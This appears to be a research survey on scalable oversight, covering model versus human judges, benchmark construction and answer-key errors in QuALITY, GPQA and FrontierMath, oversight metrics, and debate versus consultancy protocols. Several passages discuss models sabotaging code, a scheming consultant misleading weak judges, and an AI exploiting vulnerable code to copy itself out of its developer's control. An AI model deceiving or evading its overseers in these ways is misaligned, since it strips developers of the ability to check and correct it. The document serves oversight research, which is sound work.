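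The calculation also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once the previous overseer has beaten it. But an overseer who catches a model sabotaging a program knows that the model is untrustworthy and still has to fix it. The training experiments by Burns and colleagues included real chains, in which two models of intermediate size passed labels up from the smallest model to the largest. This helped with chess puzzles, made only a small difference on language benchmarks and did not help predict which replies people preferred.

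### Whether model judges behave like people

A model judge is a good substitute for a person if the two respond to arguments in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time. The order of the answers also biases these models' judgments, and they favour longer answers and their own. Even if a model and a person agree about ordinary chatbot replies, they could still believe different lies.

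Scoring debate speeches is a little closer to an overseer's job. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) replaced one of several human raters with a model and measured how well the group still agreed. With some models, the group agreed as well as it did with only human raters, and with Qwen-72B it agreed better. On this measure, two much smaller Qwen models agreed with people more than GPT-4o did. However, larger models generally agreed better with the average human score for each speech. Strong models also tended to give lower scores than people, so they may have ranked the speeches similarly but marked them more harshly. Harsher marking matters less in a debate, where the judge only has to choose a side.

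Rahman and colleagues ran their protocols with human judges and with two models as judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. In consultancy, both models, like the human judges, did better when the consultant argued for the truth and significantly worse when it didn't. Their performance was steadier in debate. So researchers using only model judges would still have found the problem with consultancy. But in debate, whether the truthful debater spoke first affected GPT-4o more than Qwen, and a researcher could easily mistake this order effect for an effect of the protocol.

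Carro and colleagues made the most direct comparison by having one person and two models judge the same debate and then discuss it. Some judges began with a true belief about the general topic and others with a false one.

| Judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, true belief | 64.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| People, false belief | 33.3% | 39.6% | 41.7% |
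| Models, true belief | 83.7% | 98.8% | no significant change from before the debate |
| Models, false belief | 22.1% | 32.6% | no significant change from before the debate |

Models that began with a true belief gained 15 points from the debate, then lost that gain in the discussion. People gained less from the debate but kept improving afterwards. A researcher who used only model judges would have greatly overestimated how much this debate helps well-informed people, and would probably have concluded that discussion does harm.

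The judges' starting beliefs also affected accuracy about twice as much for models as for people. At each stage, models that started with true beliefs were 62 to 66 points more accurate than models that started with false ones, while the difference among people was 27 to 32 points. People became more confident as they became more accurate, but the models' confidence was high throughout. This would be a serious problem for anyone using models to test a protocol that depends on the judge's stated confidence.

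The human evidence in this comparison is weak, however. The percentages are consistent with groups of 57 and 48 people. If so, the improvements from start to end amount to three people in one group and four in the other. The difference in how much the starting belief mattered is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

Model judges make it cheap to collect many verdicts, but this doesn't fully solve the problem of sample size, because models that read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues therefore treated each debate, rather than each verdict, as the unit of analysis in their tests of the model judges. By the formula for correlated answers, if verdicts on the same debate have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred of them are worth about as much as 1.1 independent verdicts.

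## Hard question sets and the source of their answers

Whether the overseer is a person or a weak model, an experiment needs questions that the overseer can't answer alone and an answer key that the researcher can trust. Experts have to be able to answer the questions, but non-experts have to fail even with plenty of time and a search engine. The key has to be reliable enough that when an overseer disagrees with it, the overseer is nearly always wrong.

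Oversight experiments need hard questions with confirmed answers, but the harder a question is, the fewer people can confirm its answer. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists QuALITY and GPQA as two question sets commonly used in these experiments. The experts who supply QuALITY's answers are ordinary readers with unlimited time. GPQA's experts have, or are working towards, doctorates in the subject.

### Building QuALITY

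For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each passage of 1,500 to 6,000 words, and each wrote ten questions about it with four options per question. About three-quarters of the final questions are about fiction, most of it science fiction.

Five other people then answered each question under a time limit. They read the question and the options, had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and then had five more seconds to choose. A question counted as hard if most of these five got it wrong but people with unlimited time got it right. Writers earned a bonus for every hard question, which encouraged them to write questions that a reader couldn't answer by searching for a phrase.

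For the untimed check, three to five people read the whole passage, answered all 20 questions and reported whether each question had a single best answer. The official answer is the majority vote of these readers and the question's writer. It differed from the writer's answer for about 4% of the questions. The team dropped any question that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions, of which 3,360 were hard.

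To estimate how well careful readers do, the team gave 367 of the questions to people who hadn't worked on those passages before. The majority vote of three such readers matched the answer key on 93.5% of the questions overall, with 97.0% on the easy ones and 89.1% on the hard ones.

The wording of the questions and options contains clues to the answer even without the passage. A language model that Pang and colleagues trained on the questions and options alone scored 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Experimenters who withhold the story therefore can't assume that their judges start from chance. Khan's judges, who chose between two options, scored 60% before they read any arguments, compared with 50% for guessing.

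### Building GPQA

David Rein and colleagues, many of them at New York University, published GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its four-option questions, which people shouldn't be able to answer just by using a search engine. Rein and his colleagues hoped that the difficulty of the questions would make realistic oversight experiments possible.

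A second specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise the question. A third specialist answered the revised version. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried to answer it, with unrestricted web access and large bonuses for correct answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that these non-experts spent over 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, while the specialists got 65%.

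Specialists disagree with the answer key 35% of the time, so either the questions or the specialists must often be wrong. Rein's team read the specialists' comments and found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist had recognised their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to about 74% (65 + 35 × 0.25). The other 26% is made up of faulty questions and mistakes the specialists didn't notice, in unknown proportions.

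The main set has 448 questions. The Diamond subset, which developers usually report, keeps 198 of them. For a question to qualify for Diamond, both specialists had to answer it correctly, although the team made an exception when one had clearly made a mistake. According to the evaluation company Vals AI, the question also qualified only if no more than one of the three non-experts answered it correctly.

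GPQA cost about $120,000, or roughly $270 for each question in its main set. QuALITY cost $9.10 per question, including the work on questions that the team later discarded. GPQA was more expensive mostly because its specialists earned almost $100 an hour.

How well questions resist search can also change over time. The non-experts scored 34% in 2023, before the questions were public and before search engines routinely put an AI-written answer above their results. A researcher who gives GPQA questions to non-experts today has to measure their unaided accuracy again.

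### What the selection does to a set

The Diamond rule makes the gap between experts and non-experts look wider than it is. If every non-expert had a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, about 73% of the questions would have at most one correct answer from three non-experts. The non-experts' recorded accuracy on those questions would be about 20%. But new non-experts would still score 34% on them, because the questions were selected only for the first three non-experts' bad luck.

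Selecting questions that experts answered correctly also inflates the experts' recorded accuracy. If every specialist had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, two specialists would both be right on 42% of the questions. Their recorded accuracy on those questions would be 100%, but new specialists would still get 65%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so some of the recorded gap is genuine, but measuring how much requires testing people who took no part in the selection. Pang and colleagues brought in new readers for this reason, though only for the untimed condition.

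Choosing questions that people fail also tends to select questions with errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, everyone who works out the right answer is marked wrong, and the question looks hard. QuALITY shows signs of this. Individual readers with unlimited time judged 92.8% of the hard questions to be answerable and unambiguous, compared with 95.1% of the easy ones, and new readers disagreed with the key on 11% of the hard questions but only 3% of the easy ones. Some of that difference must come from real difficulty, but doubtful answers in the key probably account for some of it too.

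GPQA's requirement that two specialists answer correctly helps filter out faulty questions. If 26% of the questions were faulty and specialists could only guess at those, both would match the key on one faulty question in 16, and faulty questions would make up only about 3% of those that passed. The true figure could be higher, because specialists who learned the same misconception as the question writer will match the key far more often than people who guess.

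The rule also removes every question on which specialists disagree, unless the disagreement comes from an obvious slip. The remaining questions are hard for outsiders and fairly easy for two people in the right field. Someone who oversees a system more capable than any specialist will face the kind of question that the rule removes.

### Where the answers come from

An exam key, like the one behind MMLU, records the answers the examiners accept. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared such a key with the opinions of practising doctors. Two clinicians with access to the web answered each of 319 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question. In 97 cases, neither gave the answer in the key. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the mismatch may have reflected differences between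 British and American medical practice, since the exam is American and most of the clinicians worked in Britain. The team couldn't tell which, and set those questions aside.

The team had chosen questions so that GPT-4 would be wrong on 80% of them according to the answer key, and this kind of selection strongly favors questions where the key itself is wrong. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the key is wrong on 5% of questions, about a third of the model's apparent errors will be errors in the key. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, excluded any question that leading models could answer. Its builders later had specialists review a sample in biology, chemistry and health, and the specialists disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

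The MedQA clinicians could also see GPT-4's answer. One clinician answered all 319 questions and agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of the first 149. The researchers then warned the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. On the other 170 questions, this clinician's agreement with the model fell to 57.6%, and their agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The warning may not have caused these changes, because the other clinicians' answers hardly changed and the two groups of questions were different. But experts who can see the model's answer may defer to it just as non-experts do, and a key built from their verdicts would then contain some of the model's mistakes.

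Agreement among experts is better evidence if they work independently, as GPQA's specialists did, but it does not always show that the question is sound. One GPQA question on quantum computing wrongly gave a quantum state a mathematical description that belongs to an operation on states. The first specialist admitted a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and noted that ruling out the other options would have led to that answer. Only the second specialist pointed out the faulty wording. Experts can also disagree about what counts as correct. For *FindTheFlaws*, a second expert in Lojban, a constructed language, objected to 18 of 48 grammar questions because both options broke a rule that only part of the Lojban community accepts.

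When the answer key comes from people with fuller access to the material, as in QuALITY, nobody needs special training and anyone can check the answers against the text. Such a key is very reliable about what happens in a story but less reliable about what the story means, and about 28% of a sample of 500 QuALITY questions called for interpretation. This approach also limits researchers to tasks that people can manage once they can read everything.

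Researchers can avoid judging an answer by inserting an error into a correct solution, so that they already know which step is wrong. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 do this to worked solutions to university-level problems in mathematics and related subjects, and reviewed every result by hand. They began with 187 solutions and got 95 usable pairs, each with a correct and an altered version. In four pairs, the altered solution still reached the right answer by coincidence.

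For GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and 20 specialists revised them to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web. In 19 cases the team changed the answer options, most often because a specialist couldn't build a convincing case for any of the wrong ones. Debate experiments on GPQA must have the same problem whenever a model has to defend an option that nobody can make plausible. The main weakness of inserted errors is that a deceptive model might choose quite different errors.

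Scoring a program by running it on test cases needs no expert opinion. A program that fails a valid test has a bug, though one that passes may still fail on other inputs. *FindTheFlaws* includes 648 programming problems, half of them with a bug that GPT-4 inserted and the tests caught. Two programmers reviewed each solution, and a university lecturer in computer science decided the 32 cases where they disagreed with each other or with the label. The team had also removed two further problems because the correct output depended on the Python version.

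Formal proofs give the strongest guarantee. In a language such as Lean, software checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so checking a proof doesn't require the skill needed to find it. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the original question. A subtle mistranslation could make a hard theorem trivial. Ordinary written proofs need human graders. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, a report in Scientific American, describes mathematicians who counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws looked easy to patch. Some of the proofs were borderline.

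### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

Most answer keys record only which answer is right, not why the others are wrong. If a judge rejects a flawed proof by objecting to a valid step, the verdict still counts as correct. In a debate, the honest side can also win with a bad objection, and training on that result would teach it to make more bad objections.

Recchia and colleagues noted that accuracy in debate could fall on harder questions for two reasons. Judges might follow less of the argument, or debaters on both sides might rely more on misleading arguments because the truth gave them less of an advantage. *FindTheFlaws* lets researchers check whether the winning debater named the real error, because its flawed solutions come with an expert's description of the error or its location.

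In the conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the material, without debate or any other protocol. Each model read a solution, judged it correct or flawed, and described any error. A Claude model then compared the description with the expert's. On the GPQA solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but clearly worse at identifying the error, a difference that verdicts alone would not have shown.

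The table shows how often the best model identified the expert's error, next to the comparison the team used for each kind of material.

| Material | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| GPQA Diamond solutions | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, given the correct solution too) |
| University-level problems | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, given the correct solution too) |
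| Arguments about programs | 76.8% | 59.6% (programmers) |
| Flawed arguments with the right verdict on a program | 40.1% | 26.4% (programmers) |
| Sentences about Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| Sentences about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |

The fifth row is the most worrying for oversight. Its arguments correctly state whether a program works but give a faulty explanation, and both people and models usually missed the fault. After reading some of the failures, the researchers suspect that an error is easier to find when it leads to a wrong conclusion. If that's true, a judge who agrees with a conclusion will have trouble noticing bad reasoning behind it, and can't detect the problem from the verdict alone.

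If two people found the same problem but described it differently, the scores in the comparison column understate what experts can do. Recchia and colleagues raise this possibility for the programs, where the human scores are lowest. The o3 comparison suggests a similar limit, since o3 agreed with the specialists about the first error in only 78.5% of the GPQA solutions, even with the correct solution beside the flawed one. A judge who scores 75% on that material may therefore be close to the highest measurable score.

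### When the key is wrong

Even carefully constructed question sets can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June.

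Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the correction addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The original set had 300 problems in three tiers and 50 much harder ones in a fourth. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in the first three tiers, and corrected 12 and removed seven in the fourth. These changes affected 147 of the 350 problems and left 338 in the set.

If a share *e* of the answers in a key is wrong, someone who always gives the true answer scores 1 − *e*, or about 67% when a third of the answers are wrong. To score higher, a model would have to reproduce the question writers' mistakes.

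In an oversight experiment, the effect of answer-key errors on differences between scores matters more. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and an overseer using some protocol raises that to 90%. If a random third of the key is wrong, and no answer ever matches a wrong entry, the researcher would measure 40% and 60%, a gain of 20 points instead of 30. If the researcher also believes that a perfect score is 100%, the protocol seems to have closed a third of the remaining gap (20 points out of 60), when it actually closed three-quarters (30 out of 40).

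Errors in an answer key can affect absolute scores more than comparisons between systems. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. But a sandwiching experiment depends on absolute scores, because the researcher has to know that the model is worse than the experts. With a key like the one in the first version of FrontierMath, a model could be better than every expert and still appear to have plenty of room for improvement.

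Even a correct answer key can produce wrong scores if the grader can't apply it. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) examined Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with free-form answers that another model has to compare with the key. They found 247 problems that couldn't be properly scored against the key, including 61 that relied on an image. On one of these 61, GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed the missing figure, and the grader marked it wrong.

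After cleaning the set, Ballon and colleagues compared the original grader, Omni-Judge, with GPT-5 mini on answers by five leading models. The choice of grader changed which model came first, and the two graders disagreed most on the hardest problems. Mathematicians then examined 100 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. The problem or answer key was at fault in 14 of them. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it didn't recognise that two expressions were equivalent.

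One of the 14 shows how a better answer can lose marks. The problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, the largest of which is 3 and 1. But 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini had been told to treat the key as correct, so it marked the answer wrong.

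The mathematicians consulted five AI models to settle the difficult cases, and Epoch's review of FrontierMath also began with AI. Both teams used models to help people check work that is hard to check, which is scalable oversight in practice. This is a sensible way to find errors, but the ones that remain are likely to be those the models share, which are the errors a researcher would most want to find with an independent answer key.

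### When the model passes the experts

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond subset. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 96% for its own model, GPT-6 Astra. Developers' figures for this set have held up reasonably well in the past. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer's score and Epoch AI's measurement differed by only 1.6 points, which is well within chance. Vals AI has since moved the set to its archive.

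A model that scores 96% misses about eight of the 198 questions, so even a perfect overseer could add only four points. Eight questions are far too few to compare protocols, and some of them may not be the model's mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* marks seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because specialists disagreed with their answers. These seven may not be among the questions GPT-6 Astra misses, but the two numbers are close enough that we can't assume an overseer who replaces the model's answer with the key's has corrected a mistake.

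GPQA's answer key is still useful because each answer comes from someone who knew that particular topic and from two colleagues who agreed. Together, these three people can be more reliable than any single specialist, and more reliable than a model that outscores each of them individually. Researchers can still assign a strong model a wrong answer and test whether a judge notices. A very capable model may improve such an experiment, since the pilots with code failed partly because the models made too many mistakes. However, sandwiching needs a frontier model that tries to answer and often fails where experts succeed, and GPQA no longer provides this situation.

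A harder set restores that situation for a while. By June 2026, according to Digital Applied, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 88% on the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath. Human experts are also hard to find at this level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on the easier tiers in which teams of people averaged about 30% after an adjustment for difficulty. Counting every problem that at least one team solved gives 52%. Epoch doubted the adjustment, and the problems predate the correction, but the result suggests that the only dependable expert on a given problem may be its author. Epoch has published only twelve of the problems. Keeping the rest secret makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training, but it also keeps outside mathematicians from finding mistakes.

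On existing question sets, older models still perform better than non-experts and worse than experts. Recchia and colleagues found several tasks in *FindTheFlaws* on which Llama 3.3 70B was clearly worse than a second model, which was worse than the experts or the best model. Llama could serve as the overseer, the second model as the model being overseen, and the experts or best model as the source of correct answers. However, an older model may also be worse at misleading people. GPT-4's weak arguments kept Michael's team from seeing the advantage of debate, and a protocol that works on an older model could fail on a newer one for a similar reason.

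Withholding information from the judge works however capable the model is, since a judge who can't see a story won't know what's in it, even if the debaters are superhuman. If the judge is a model, the texts have to be new, because QuALITY's passages are freely available online and may have been in the model's training data. However, a better model doesn't make this gap in information any more like a gap in skill.

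Machine-checked answers are the only option that doesn't need people who are better than the model. Epoch AI has a list of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and counts 17 that somebody has solved since it compiled the list. For solutions from its own tests, it links to Lean proofs where these are public. No answer key existed for those problems beforehand. A researcher could give a non-expert a proof in ordinary language, ask whether it is right, and score the verdict against the formal version. But this works only in mathematics and some kinds of programming, not for medical advice or the other fuzzy tasks for which Cotra proposed sandwiching.

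## Measuring progress and comparing protocols

The choice of measure can change which protocol looks best. Researchers usually use judge accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match the answer key. It is easy to understand, but a judge can score well without providing any oversight.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows this with a deliberately useless protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score over 90% and beat most protocols in which a weak judge has to evaluate the answers.

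### Accuracy when the model is wrong

OpenTrust fails as soon as we look only at the questions the model gets wrong. Suppose the model is right on a share *m* of the questions, and the judge reaches the right verdict on a share *r* of those and a share *w* of the others. Overall accuracy is then

*mr* + (1 − *m*)*w*.

OpenTrust has *r* = 1 and *w* = 0. If the model is right 90% of the time, *w* gets only a tenth of the weight in the overall score, so a protocol can catch far more of the model's mistakes and barely improve its score. But *w* is also inadequate alone, because a judge who rejects everything gets *w* = 1, so researchers need to report both.

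Some combine them in a measure called macro-F1. For a judge who labels solutions as correct or incorrect, each label gets a score of

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *e*),

where *c* is the number of solutions that rightly received that label and *e* is the judge's total number of mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all of them is 80% accurate, with an F1 of 0.89 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is 0.44. Another judge approves 70 of the good solutions and rejects 10 of the bad ones. That judge is also 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.69.

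### Confidence, cost and rare failures

Calibration compares judges' stated confidence with how often they are right. A judge who always defers to a model that is right 90% of the time, and always claims 90% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which tenth of the answers is wrong. Calibration is therefore useful only alongside a measure of whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

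Cost per judgment is the total spending on people and computation divided by the number of verdicts. A low figure can be misleading if the verdicts catch few mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. One protocol costs $2 per answer and catches two mistakes, while another costs $5 and catches six. The first is cheaper per judgment but costs $100 for each mistake it catches, compared with about $83 for the second. Neither figure includes the harm from the mistakes that the protocol misses.

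For some uses, that harm could come almost entirely from a few cases. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a single piece of vulnerable code that lets an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control. Worst-case error is the judge's error rate on the kind of case where the protocol works worst, and small experiments reveal very little about it. If a judge makes no mistakes on 300 independent questions, the true error rate could still be about 1% (after *n* questions with no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limit is approximately 3/*n*). Even that limit assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones, and a model acting to mislead its overseer would look for questions that differ from them.

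### How much of the gap a protocol closes

Accuracy scores from tasks of different difficulty are hard to compare. Gap recovered, which Burns and colleagues used in their training experiments, puts them on a common scale:

gap recovered = (assisted − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

The weak model's score was the obvious baseline in those experiments, but an experiment with human judges has several possible baselines. On MMLU, the average participant in Bowman's chat experiment scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model. The ceiling is the published estimate for experts, 90.0%. If the baseline is the unaided participant's score, participants with the model recovered 18.2 / 32.8, or 55%, of the gap. If it is the model's own score with its strongest method, 65.6%, they recovered 9.8 / 24.4, or 40%.

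A third baseline is the answer-or-defer strategy, which by the simple formula would have scored 75.6% on MMLU and about 72% on QuALITY.

| Baseline | Gap recovered, MMLU | Gap recovered, QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 55% | 63% |
| Model alone, strongest method | 40% | 37% |
| Answering what one knows, deferring on the rest | −1% | 22% |

The same MMLU result can therefore count as closing more than half the gap or none of it. The right baseline depends on the question. A study of whether a chatbot helps people with exams should compare people who have one with people who don't. For oversight, the important question is what the person adds to the model, so the lower rows matter more. Recchia and colleagues likewise want researchers to check whether protocols outperform simple deference.

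The measure also depends on the ceiling, and the 90% for MMLU was only an assumption. If experts would score 95%, the first figure in the table falls to 48%, and at 85% it rises to 65%. The measure also becomes unstable as models approach the ceiling. With a baseline of 88% and a ceiling of 90%, one extra right answer in a hundred closes half the gap.

### Whether honesty pays

Developers may want to use a protocol's verdicts as a training signal. In that case, they need to know what behaviour the verdicts would reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure for this, the agent score difference (ASD). The experimenter runs the protocol twice on a question with two possible answers. In one run, the model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of *p*_T. In the other, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer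 a probability of *p*_F. Then

ASD = log *p*_T − log *p*_F.

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two is about 0.29. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. This judge would side with the model in both runs, but a model trained to persuade the judge would still get a higher reward for telling the truth. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, which is the right score for a judge who believes the model whatever it says.

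In a debate where two copies of a model speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so *p*_F is 1 − *p*_T. If the judge assigns the true answer a probability of 80%, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or 1.39. An unaided judge can be scored the same way, as if the model earned its reward by agreeing with what the judge already believed. Researchers can use this difference to compare protocols without deciding how often the consultant should lie.

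The researchers tried the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The debaters and consultants were more capable models, some of which could use a calculator. The researchers scored the results with a version of the measure based on Brier scores, which use squared errors instead of logarithms. The maximum on that scale is 2.

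Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke simultaneously. The unaided judge scored 1.24. A judge who read a single one-sided argument, a simplified stand-in for RLHF, scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could also question the model, scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the questioning let consultants manipulate the judge. That's possible, but the consultants also had different instructions, under which the correctness of their arguments didn't matter and their only goal was to convince the judge. The experiment can't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of the questioning. The team describes the experiment as small and demonstrative.

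The measure also depends on models being able to imitate a competent liar when told to, and the failed pilots with code show that they can't always do this. An average can also hide the questions on which lying works better than telling the truth. If the difference is 1 on 99 questions and −3 on the hundredth, the average is 0.96. The researchers therefore suggest that future work also look at the worst differences.

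### The dispute over consultancy

Most debate experiments use assigned consultancy as the baseline, so a judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%. Beating this baseline mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. The baseline also gets easier to beat as models improve. Khan's team found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate, so debate's lead could grow even if judges' accuracy with debate stayed the same.

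Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed letting the model choose which side to argue, even if it might be scheming against its overseers, provided developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Suppose its best argument for the true answer would earn 70% confidence from the judge, and its best argument for the false answer would earn 60%. A model that training has pushed towards the higher reward will argue for the truth, even if it would have preferred to mislead. The overseer then takes the model's chosen side as the final answer. This works on the questions that have a positive agent score difference.

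Roger argues that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. If true arguments are only slightly more convincing on average and judges are very erratic, a judge who compares one argument from each side will do little better than chance. But a consultant that can't predict the judge's errors should argue for the truth every time, because that gives it the best odds of convincing the judge. This example assumes that hearing the arguments side by side doesn't make the true one more convincing. Roger also points out that an open consultant can work through a long calculation before choosing an answer. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do that, since the calculation might support the opponent.

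Akbir Khan, the lead author of the 2024 debate study, objected that nothing in consultancy guarantees the truth an advantage. He could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and Khan thinks this comparison accounts for most of debate's advantage. When a judge finds both sides equally convincing, a scheming open consultant can argue for the wrong one every time, whereas a randomly assigned consultant would argue for the right one half the time. Roger replies that if overseers knew a judge would find both sides of a question equally convincing, they should toss a coin instead of consulting the model.

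A researcher who had worked on debate and consultancy experiments defended random assignment in another comment on Roger's post. If a model is right 90% of the time, judges can score 90% by deferring to it, so it is hard to see what a protocol has added. With random assignment, deferring scores only 50%, which makes the useful information easier to measure. Random assignment also gives researchers as many wrong cases as right ones, while 100 judgments of such a model would otherwise include only about ten of its mistakes. The commenter agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline, but thought the fair comparison was a form of debate in which the model also chooses its side.

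Both positions make sense for different purposes. Random assignment is a good way to test whether an opponent's arguments help a judge who faces a dishonest debater, but a poor way to decide whether to use debate with a model that is usually right.

### Nine tasks with weak model judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of consultancy on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the judge could not see the article, as in the earlier experiments with QuALITY. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, nothing was hidden from the judge. The ninth used questions with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were the small Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

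When debaters and consultants were assigned the answers they argued for, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Debate compared much less favourably with a judge answering alone. When the article was hidden, all the judges except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than without one. But even the weak models among them did better still when they could read the article themselves instead.

When judges could see everything the debaters could, the effect of debate depended on the judge. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues consider these last two, the mid-capability judges, the most relevant to scalable oversight.

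The team then looked at cases where the model argued for its own answer. They selected the existing transcripts in which it had been assigned that answer, rather than training it to be convincing as Roger had proposed. The model was right on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

Debate no longer had an overall lead. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. But judges were much more likely to notice that the model had chosen a wrong answer in a debate than in consultancy, though they were also somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

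These results are compatible with the ones for assigned answers, because the same judges can produce either ranking depending on how often the model is right. The figures below are invented to show how.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy when the model is right | 95% | 85% |
| Judge's accuracy when the model is wrong | 15% | 50% |
| Overall, if the model is right 50% of the time | 55.0% | 67.5% |
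| Overall, if the model is right 84% of the time | 82.2% | 79.4% |

With these figures, judges are more accurate with consultancy than with debate once the model is right more than about 78% of the time, though they still catch over three times as many of its mistakes with debate. When the model is right 84% of the time, a judge who always agreed with it would be more accurate than judges using either protocol, but would catch none of its mistakes.

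Which error is worse depends on the use. In training, developers who reward a wrong answer teach the model to repeat the mistake, while those who fail to reward a right answer mainly lose some useful training data. Kenton and colleagues therefore have reason to regard debate's higher accuracy on wrong answers as its main advantage for training, although their experiments didn't involve any.

### A critic that is free to agree

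*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, describes a version of debate in which neither side is forced to lie. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

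The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule that transforms coloured grids. The judge could see everything, and the answers could be checked automatically. They reported macro-F1 instead of accuracy because consultancy makes judges more inclined to approve.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
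|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. The critic often gave judges something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

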